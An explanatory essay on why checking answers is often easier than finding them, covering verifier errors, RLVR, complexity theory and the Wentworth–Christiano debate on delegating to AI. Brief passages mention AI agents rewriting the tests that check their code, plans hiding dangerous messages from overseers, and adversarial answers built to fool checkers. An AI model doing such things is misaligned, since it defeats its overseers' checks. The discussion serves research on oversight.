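# Why checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and when AI can improve itself by search without a clear specification

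## What checking, searching and specifying mean

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. This difference has become important in artificial intelligence because a computer can generate thousands of candidate answers. If there is a quick and reliable check, a system can keep the candidates that pass and use them to produce better ones. Mathematicians have such checks in proof assistants (programs that confirm a formal proof line by line), and programmers have them in test suites. Most other kinds of work have no such check, and researchers disagree about how much the method can achieve there.

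*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, gives examples of how the difficulty of checking an answer compares with that of finding one. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour of trying digits against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again, which takes about as much work as finding the sum. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. Complexity theory has an exact version of the sudoku case, the class NP of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but most of the tasks people want AI to do have no such exact description.

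Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier. A competition mathematics problem takes seconds to mark with an answer key, and with a good set of test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read every submitted program. Somebody still has to solve the problem or write the tests first.

### Goal, specification and verifier

The goal, the specification and the verifier are easy to confuse. The goal is what someone actually wants. The specification is a statement of what counts as a good answer. The verifier is the procedure, program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "verifier" more narrowly, for checks that are guaranteed to be sound, and calls a model that scores answers without such a guarantee a "judge". The broader definition above is more convenient for comparing exact checks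 with fallible ones.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who wants a program to sort a list of numbers and writes a specification requiring only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a proof checker will certify it. The checker works correctly, but the specification omits the condition that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Amster and colleagues also assembled a benchmark that includes 182 small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, whose English descriptions disagree with their formal contracts. All 182 pass verification. Because the benchmark was designed to produce that result, it shows that the proof checker cannot catch such mistakes, but not how often programmers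 make them.

Suppose the programmer now repairs the specification and uses ten test lists as the verifier. A program that has only stored the ten expected outputs will pass, but it will fail on an eleventh list. The specification is right, but the verifier doesn't fully check it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) notes that tests cover finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Often nobody writes a specification at all. The programmer looks at the first screen of a long output, sees the numbers going up and approves it. That quick look is then the verifier and stands in for the goal directly, so any fault further down the list gets through.

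A goal can be unclear even before anyone tries to state it formally. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible, and only the person who asked can say which is right. Lahiri considers this the main bottleneck in getting reliable code from AI, because a programmer can test code against a specification but can test the specification only against what the user had in mind.

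Automatic checks can also fail in more mundane ways. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes verification runs that crash because of missing software or a resource limit, so a system may record a correct program as a failure. It also describes models that tamper with the check. An AI agent with permission to edit files can rewrite the tests used to check its program, and even a flawless specification does not protect against this.

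Whatever their source, these errors take two forms. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, like the empty list. A false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares text and so may fail to match "1/2" with "0.5". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds answers such as "3 hours" that differ from the key only in their units. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

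The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A verifier can avoid all false negatives by accepting every answer, or all false positives by rejecting every answer, so neither rate means much alone. *Veritas* (2026) is a system in which a language model writes verifiers for other models' tasks. Its instructions forbid verifiers that always pass or always fail, and they forbid exact matching on any field where the task does not call for it.

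Both rates also depend on what counts as right. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) shows a model's solution to an arithmetic problem that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. Accepting this solution is a false positive if the goal is sound reasoning, but not if the goal is only a correct final number. Someone therefore has to choose the goal before anyone can measure either rate.

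### One turn of a search loop

A search loop generates candidates, scores them with a verifier, and uses the best to start the next round. The same 2026 paper on verifying reasoning describes a simple version for mathematics problems, in which a language model writes eight solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. The researchers filter the solutions and fine-tune the model on those that pass, which means adjusting its internal weights so that similar solutions become more likely. The adjusted model then begins the next round. Any mistake in the verifier affects what the loop keeps. For example, a filter that checks only final answers lets the solution with 9 × 5 = 50 into the training set, while one that recalculates every step keeps it out.

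Methods differ mainly in what they do with the score. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest score. This does not train the model, so it will be no better at the next question. The verifier has to be available when the model is in use. There is usually no answer key then, so the verifier is often a learned judge, which is a model trained or prompted to score answers.

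Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the score to change the model. It resembles the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLVR as nearly the same procedure with the reward model made optional. In its place stands an automatic check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns those bare verdicts into a training signal by comparing attempts at the same problem:

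advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi observe that this calculation works for any yes-or-no reward, so training makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely.

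Evolutionary search uses scores to select which candidates become parents of the next generation. A model alters those candidates, the verifier scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The candidates improve over time, while the model's weights typically stay the same. Google's AlphaEvolve works this way, and one of the problems Wei mentions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. A system that excels at only one problem would be a failure in ordinary machine learning, but here, as Wei says, the single solution is all that anyone wants.

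The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that both approaches search for something that passes a check. Evolutionary search looks for a solution, while RLVR looks for a policy, or way of answering, whose solutions pass across a whole set of training problems. AlphaEvolve needs a verifier that works on the open problem itself, but RLVR needs one only for its training problems. It can train on old competition problems with an answer key and then face new ones without it, where, according to the post, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as finding it. RLVR therefore depends on the skill carrying over to new problems. The methods are also easy to combine because, as Chen and colleagues note, the same scoring signal can rank a model's answers and later train the model on them.

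### Verifier's law

Wei's essay goes beyond the observation that some tasks are easy to check. Its "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
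2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond pass and fail.

A neural network improves through many small adjustments, so it can learn more from a task that meets these conditions, which allows many adjustments and provides a lot of information for each. The fifth condition is the easiest to meet, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score.

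Although it is called a law, this is a conjecture. There is no unit of verifiability, so "proportional" cannot be meant literally. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains too few hard-to-check tasks for a good comparison. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a problem AI hasn't solved is not solvable. Wei also made a bolder prediction with a timeframe, that within "the next few years" AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

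Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view in *Verifiability*, with a shorter list of conditions. A task suits the new methods if a system can restart it, attempt it many times efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. Karpathy contrasts this with older software, which could automate only what people could specify, in the sense of writing out the procedure step by step. Nobody can write out the steps for recognising a face, but anyone with labelled photographs can check the result. A system that learns from checks still needs a specification in the other sense, a statement of what counts as a good answer. If that statement is weak, the verifier has no reliable standard to apply.

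Verifiability may also depend on who attempts the task. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a test in which twelve language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. The author graded three attempts per model against fourteen requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as correct or incorrect, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that a check could barely have distinguished better ones from worse, and in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for this kind of training. This is only one task, and a published paper had already described the correct result, so the finding may not apply to work without such a description. Still, it suggests some caution about calling a task uncheckable based on what current models produce.

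### Kinds of weak specification

A specification is weak if it is incomplete or disputed, or if testing answers against it is too slow, expensive or dangerous. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, objects to treating all hard-to-verify tasks as one category, comparing this to "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One way to divide them is by which of Wei's conditions they fail. These kinds overlap (a trial of the bison diet would be both expensive and slow), but they need different remedies.

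Some tasks have objectively correct answers but take a lot of time or money to check. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) points out that a reader can find out whether a web address in a model's answer exists by clicking on it. Finding out whether the page supports the claim takes longer, and fact-checking a whole essay may take longer than writing it did. The difficulty is checking at scale, and more money or better tools can partly solve it. One commenter on the LessWrong list expects AI to automate expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than the other kinds, which seems right if time and money are the only obstacles.

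Tasks that are slow to check are harder to deal with. Hiring more doctors would not reveal any sooner what a diet does over ten years, and a long-range forecast can't be checked until the date it predicts. People usually turn to a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the goal, such as weight lost after six weeks. The proxy is faster to check, but it introduces a new gap between what the verifier measures and the goal.

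Disputed tasks don't meet the condition of objective truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives the example of steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a given direction is worth pursuing. Competent researchers can disagree about that after reading the same papers. In Lahiri's duplicates example, asking the user settles the matter. Here nobody can settle it, so a verifier's single verdict is in effect one side's opinion.

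On some tasks, people agree but are wrong in the same direction. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Automated testing showed that an empty result also satisfies it, which the reviewers had missed. Wei's fourth condition, low noise, covers this case only loosely. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, because the errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't correct an error they all share. Models trained to judge answers can have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues list several techniques for preventing an answer's length from influencing the score these models give it.

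Finally, some answers are unsafe to test. A team can't safely deploy a powerful AI system just to find out whether it will behave well with real responsibilities, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use. None of Wei's five conditions quite covers this problem. Karpathy's requirement that a system be able to start again does, because a search loop improves by trying again after it fails, which it can't do if a failure is irreversible.

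## What complexity theory proves about checking and finding

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the problem. Its conjecture that P ≠ NP is an exact but narrower version of the everyday idea that checking is easier than finding, and nobody has proved it.

### P, NP and certificates

The problems theorists work with are families of yes-or-no questions. Subset sum, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. Each combination of list and target is a separate instance. An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm answers every instance correctly.

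NP is the class of problems whose yes answers are easy to confirm with some help. The help is a certificate, extra information that comes with an answer and lets a verifier confirm it quickly. A problem is in NP if there is an efficient verifier V such that, for every instance x,

the answer to x is yes if and only if some short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept

where "short" means that the length of w is at most a fixed power of the length of x. For subset sum, w is simply the subset. No certificate can make V accept an instance whose answer is no, so V has no false positives. The definition does not require certificates for no answers, and it leaves open how anyone would find w.

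Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can work out the answer unaided can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. These are yes-or-no problems, but an efficient way to decide whether a subset adds up to the target would also provide an efficient way to find one. If the answer is yes for the full list, someone could remove the first number and ask again. If the answer is still yes, the number can stay off the list. If it is now no, the number must belong to the subset, so they add it to the subset and subtract it from the target. After one question for each number, they have the whole subset.

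The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can immediately check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. This problem, subset sum and tens of thousands of others are "NP-complete", which means that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

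### How large the gap is

Suppose we have a list of 40 numbers and want to find a subset that adds up to a given target. Checking a proposed subset takes at most 39 additions and one comparison with the target. A brute-force search may have to try every subset. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2^40 subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million subsets per second, the search could take almost 13 days.

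In 1974 Horowitz and Sahni published a much faster method than brute force. The survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) presents it as the classic improvement on naive search. The method splits the list into two halves of 20 numbers. Each half has only 2^20 (1,048,576) subsets, so a computer can list every sum each half can produce and sort both lists. It then adds the smallest sum from the first list to the largest from the second. If the total is below the target, it moves to the next larger sum in the first list, and if the total is above the target, it moves to the next smaller sum in the second.

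With the numbers 3, 8, 11 and 17 and a target of 25, the first half gives the sums 0, 3, 8 and 11, and the second half gives 0, 11, 17 and 28. The computer tries 0 + 28, which is too large, then 0 + 17 and 3 + 17, which are too small, and then 8 + 17, which is 25. It never has to go back. Since 0 + 17 is too small, for instance, 0 plus any smaller sum from the second half is also too small. For 40 numbers, this last stage takes at most about two million steps, and an ordinary laptop can do the whole job in seconds, though it needs enough memory for two lists of about a million sums each.

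So most of the gap between 39 additions and 1.1 trillion trials came from a poor search method. The best known method can also change after a long time. In April 2026, *Subset Balancing and Generalized Subset Sum via Lattices* (2026) still listed as a central open question whether any algorithm could beat the split-list method's 2^(n/2) growth on the hardest lists of n numbers. In October, Ye and Li answered it in *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026) with an algorithm that takes about 2^(0.499999n) steps. For 40 numbers, this saves only 29 of about a million steps, before any overheads, so it has no practical use at this size. For random lists, methods that rely on plausible but unproved assumptions need about 2^(0.283n) steps, or a few thousand for 40 numbers, again before overheads.

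A much larger example is RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge in cryptography. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number like this into its two prime factors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two 135-digit factors, which Weis found on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

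Checking the result takes one multiplication, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Anyone who checks the full multiplication doesn't need to trust Weis, Claude or the software.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports the second factoring record in 16 days. The 2048-bit numbers in common use remain out of reach of ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that they must stay out of reach. Factoring is in NP, but theorists do not believe that it is NP-complete, so an efficient method could exist even if P ≠ NP. RSA-896 shows a huge gap between the work of checking factors and the work of finding them with the best method known so far.

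### What P ≠ NP would and would not establish

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of subset sum, or of any other NP-complete problem. Better algorithms could then narrow the gap between checking and finding for those problems but never close it. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that proving the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres also required ruling out every possible arrangement.

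AI has already settled a related question. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the entries of a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers calculate large determinants efficiently, but nobody knew a comparable method for the permanent. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications could produce it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November 2026.

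Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which is faster than any fixed power of n. The proof covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, whereas P ≠ NP concerns every kind of program. It is strong evidence that such separations can be proved, but P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

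Even settling whether P = NP might matter little in practice, because both classes concern how work grows as inputs get longer without limit. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient, yet for 40 numbers it would need about 10^160 steps, far more than brute force. P = NP could therefore be true but have no practical use. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. According to Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the hypothesis was that finding out whether a logical formula in n true-or-false variables can be made true takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

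OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the parameters OpenAI chose, the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method will never beat the technique that practical solvers already use.

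Those solvers can work well even if P ≠ NP. It would only mean that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and the instances people care about may not be among them. If all 40 numbers in a subset-sum problem are below 100, for example, no total can reach 4,000. A computer can keep a table of the reachable totals and update it once for each number, which takes at most about 160,000 steps. Many practical lists don't contain the very large numbers that make the problem hard. For the same reason, P ≠ NP is too weak for cryptography, which needs typical keys to be hard to break, not just a few rare ones.

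Finally, the P versus NP question covers only problems that come with a V. Finding a formal proof of limited length is such a problem, since a proof assistant can check each line, and Fortnow notes that P = NP would make it possible to find such proofs efficiently. The question doesn't cover whether a bison-and-broccoli diet is healthy or whether a direction of research is worth pursuing, because nobody has written down an efficient procedure that accepts exactly the right answers. Proving either P = NP or P ≠ NP would not show how to answer those questions or that their answers are easy to check.

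### "There exists" and "for all"

A yes answer to an NP problem claims that something exists, such as a subset, a group of friends or a pair of factors, and producing it confirms the claim. In the class co-NP, a yes answer claims that no such thing exists. For example, the claim that no subset of the 40 numbers hits the target can be refuted with a single subset that does. But nobody knows a type of short certificate that would confirm the claim for every list where it is true, so a verifier may have to repeat the search.

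Claims that something is safe or free of faults usually have this form. Suppose someone claims that a program never crashes, and the program takes one 64-bit number as input. A single run on a bad input disproves the claim, but confirming it by testing means trying all 18 billion billion inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a plan that might contain a dangerous hidden message. Even if the plan contains no such message, it is hard to tell that by reading it.

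Some "for all" claims do have short certificates. For example, the two primes that Weis published certify that RSA-896 has no factor between 2 and 10^134. Both are larger than 10^134, efficient tests can confirm that they are prime, and a product of two primes has no other factors except 1 and itself. Mathematical proofs often replace an impossible number of separate checks with one argument in this way. It is not known whether every claim in co-NP has a short certificate, but most theorists expect that some don't. Proving that some don't would also prove P ≠ NP.

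The same commenter suggests that some questions about plans are even harder, such as whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. As in chess, the answer depends on every possible response, every reply to it, and so on. Many questions of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A verifier can check even these by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover over many rounds. Fortnow mentions this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and it helped inspire proposals for debate between AI systems.

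Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however much time and memory it has, can correctly decide for every program and input whether the program would eventually stop if it ran with no time limit. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's prediction about D must be wrong, so H cannot exist.

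Here too, a yes answer is easier to confirm than a no answer. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but no amount of waiting will confirm that a program never stops.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost everything people want to know about what programs do. As Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato state it in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, any nontrivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. "Semantic" means that the property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and "nontrivial" means that some programs have it and others lack it. Sorting lists correctly is one such property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has it. To find out whether a program P stops, a user could write a program Q that runs P and then sorts Q's own input. Q sorts correctly exactly when P stops, so the checker would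 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem allows useful program checkers if they may decline to answer. Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a claim about it and answers either "true" or "don't know". Such a verifier can avoid ever answering "true" for a false claim, but for any nontrivial set of semantic claims it must answer "don't know" for some true ones.

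The same paper also proves a version of the asymmetry between checking and finding. It compares verifiers with "analysers", which receive only the program and must produce a true claim about it, for instance that its output always lies between 1 and 5. Anyone with an analyser can build an equally powerful verifier by running the analyser and checking whether its claim implies the proposed one. The reverse is possible if there are finitely many possible claims, because the analyser can try each one on the verifier and combine those that pass. If there are infinitely many, as with ranges of numbers, no general method turns a verifier into an equally powerful analyser.

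Unlike P ≠ NP, this result has been proved. It concerns what is possible regardless of how long it takes, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a given check will save a programmer. But it shows that for one important kind of work, coming up with true statements about a program is strictly harder than checking them.

### When producing is easier than recognising

Some tasks also seem easier to do than to check. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to produce a large semiprime by multiplying two large primes. But someone given only a 270-digit product has no known efficient way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it.

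Another commenter uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string in a way nobody knows how to reverse. Anyone can pick a large prime and compute its hash, but recognising that a given string is the hash of a prime seems to require guessing the prime.

In both examples the producer knows something the verifier does not. The two primes are a certificate for the semiprime, and the original prime is a certificate for the hash. If the producer hands over the certificate, the check is easy again, so both problems are in NP. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what information comes with it.

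The word "produce" has also changed its meaning. Another commenter observes that the producer usually has to solve a problem set by somebody else, but here may choose any example that has the required property. Making some semiprime is much easier than factoring one that somebody else has chosen. Similarly, a company that asks for "some secure program" lets the producer choose the program, while a company that asks whether a particular program is secure does not.

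### The argument between Wentworth and Christiano

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, disputes the idea that complexity theory shows verification to be generally easier than generation. Wentworth paraphrases P ≠ NP as the much less impressive claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample to the general rule is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no procedure can verify, for every program, whether it stops.

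Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that most people's confidence that checking is easier has little to do with P and NP. They know from experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with much less effort than it took to commit, and that they can recognise useful software they could not have written. These cases matter for deciding whether to delegate work to AI because people ordinarily delegate in situations like these.

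He also thinks that the halting example depends on borderline cases. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, anyone can make a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall", but the person who asked for it can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, someone who asked for a program that stops could reject one if whether it stops depends on a deep question in logic.

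Rejecting unclear cases is a sound way around the halting problem when clear cases are enough. For example, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls will never approve one that runs forever. It will reject many good programs, but the producer can write another. This method accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. It fails if every useful answer is also hard to check, as with large operating systems, which need loops.

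Another reply in the thread is closer to the mathematics. Suppose we fix a problem and allow any proof system that proves all true answers and no false ones. If an algorithm always finds a proof when one exists, a verifier can accept an empty certificate and run that algorithm itself, so checking is no harder than finding. The commenter concedes that this is only the well-known fact that P is contained in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems checking is feasible and finding is not, whatever the proof system.

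This argument is correct, but it doesn't contradict Wentworth's example. The argument is about solving a given problem, while Wentworth compares making your own example with judging someone else's. It also requires an algorithm that finishes on every instance, and the halting problem has none. In practice it guarantees little, because the verifier it describes checks an answer by solving the problem again, as with the 900-digit addition, which doesn't help a verifier that lacks the time or skill to do that.

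Wentworth accepted that borderline cases are one source of difficulty but thought the more general one is an adversary. Someone who wants to deceive a checker will look for an answer that seems clearly fine to both the checker and the person relying on it. They won't send a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because that looks doubtful and invites a second request. Asking for another attempt doesn't help when an answer raises no suspicion.

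He added that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work whose results they can judge. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on the same terms either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching a fault.

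They differ here partly because they apply different standards. A meaningful chance of detection can be enough when faults are small, repeated and punishable, as with padded expense claims, but not when a single missed fault does irreversible damage.

Christiano's strongest argument uses the difference between "there exists" and "for all". Security is hard to verify, he says, because an attacker can concentrate on one weak point while the defender has to cover the entire program. But once someone finds a weak point and shows it to others, they can usually confirm it quickly. If AI systems help to search for faults, human overseers can judge specific claims instead of inspecting everything themselves. He looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

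Another commenter asked what happens when the accusations stop. In Christiano's method, a helper finds a fault, the programmer repairs it, and the cycle repeats until the helper finds no more. This turns one large "for all" claim into many small "there exists" claims, each easy to settle. But when the cycle ends, the overseer still has no proof that the program does what they want. They know only that the helper failed to find another fault, and the strength of that evidence depends on the helper's skill and honesty.

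Christiano had asked for a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after somebody points it out, and said that he had not seen one. Wentworth's last objection was that such cases would be hard to notice even if they were common, because nobody could easily confirm them, so not having seen one is weak evidence that they are rare. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are unreliable, which suggests that a lawyer can expose a flaw in the other side's argument without the jury being able to follow. As another reader pointed out, juries may also go wrong because they misunderstand the legal standard or choose to ignore it, so the example does not establish much.

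Christiano had a better answer to the problem of unseen cases, which was to look for partial ones. If there are flaws that no expert could ever confirm, there should also be flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and researchers can count those. They can also study cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who cannot convince anyone that a program has a vulnerability can demonstrate the vulnerability by attacking the program. These tests are fair for software, but much weaker for a long-range forecast or a judgement about a research programme, where there is nothing to attack and no result for years.

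Many of Wentworth's and Christiano's claims are compatible. Wentworth is right that no procedure can judge every program, and Christiano is right that a buyer who can insist on clear programs does not need such a procedure. It is easy to confirm a fault once someone has found it, but not to confirm that there are none. They disagree about how often a capable producer can make a wrong answer that looks right to the verifier and survives criticism from a capable helper. Wentworth suspects this happens more often than people notice, and Christiano thinks it is rare enough for delegation to work. Neither P ≠ NP nor Rice's theorem bears on that frequency, which depends on the particular producer, helper and judge, so only experiments can measure it.

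## How a checker's errors limit what a search can find

A search loop succeeds only if at least one of its attempts is correct and the verifier picks a correct one. Making more attempts makes it more likely that one is correct, but does not make the verifier better at recognising it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements coverage and precision. Both have short formulas, which explain much of what researchers have since measured.

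### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is right is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.01 and N = 100, coverage is about 63%. It rises to about 95% with 300 attempts and to more than 99.99% with 1,000. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is therefore almost certain to produce at least one right answer if it makes enough attempts.

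Brown and colleagues tested this in 2024 by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that were weak for the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, one open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The repositories' own test suites checked the answers, so increasing coverage, the share of faults fixed by at least one attempt, also raised the score.

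On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model had to choose the answer without an answer key, the best result over the same range rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The right answer was nearly always among the attempts, but the system usually submitted a different one. Coverage slightly overstates the models' ability, since it counts a right final answer however the model reached it. One tiny model's coverage went from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 attempts, and some of that was probably lucky guessing.

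The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measures the effect of this assumption on the same MATH data. The model solves a problem 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

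### Precision

Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and a model makes 10,000 attempts with p = 0.2. It produces 2,000 right answers, of which the verifier accepts 1,900, and 8,000 wrong ones, of which it accepts 400. So 1,900 of the 2,300 accepted answers are right, or 83%. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

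On a harder problem with p = 0.01, the same verifier accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 16% of what it accepts is right. The share is this low because there are now many more wrong answers to accept by mistake, even though the verifier's error rates are unchanged. (Screening for a rare disease has the same difficulty, and most positive results can be false even with a good test.) To reach 91%, f has to fall to 0.001. Raising t to 1, so that the verifier accepts every right answer, gives only 17%. This is a problem for search, because people most want to draw thousands of attempts when p is small.

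Iyengar combines the two formulas. If a system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right is the share of accepted answers that are right multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. In the hard example, this chance is 7% with 10 attempts and 16% with 100. It is still 16% with 1,000, although by then a right answer is almost certainly among the attempts. A system that submits the highest-scoring answer has a different limit, which depends on how many of the top-scoring answers are right.

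Real verifiers can be far worse than the one in this example. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. With those rates and p = 0.2, only 38% of the answers it accepted would be right. On the same benchmark, a checker that compared final answers with a key rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones.

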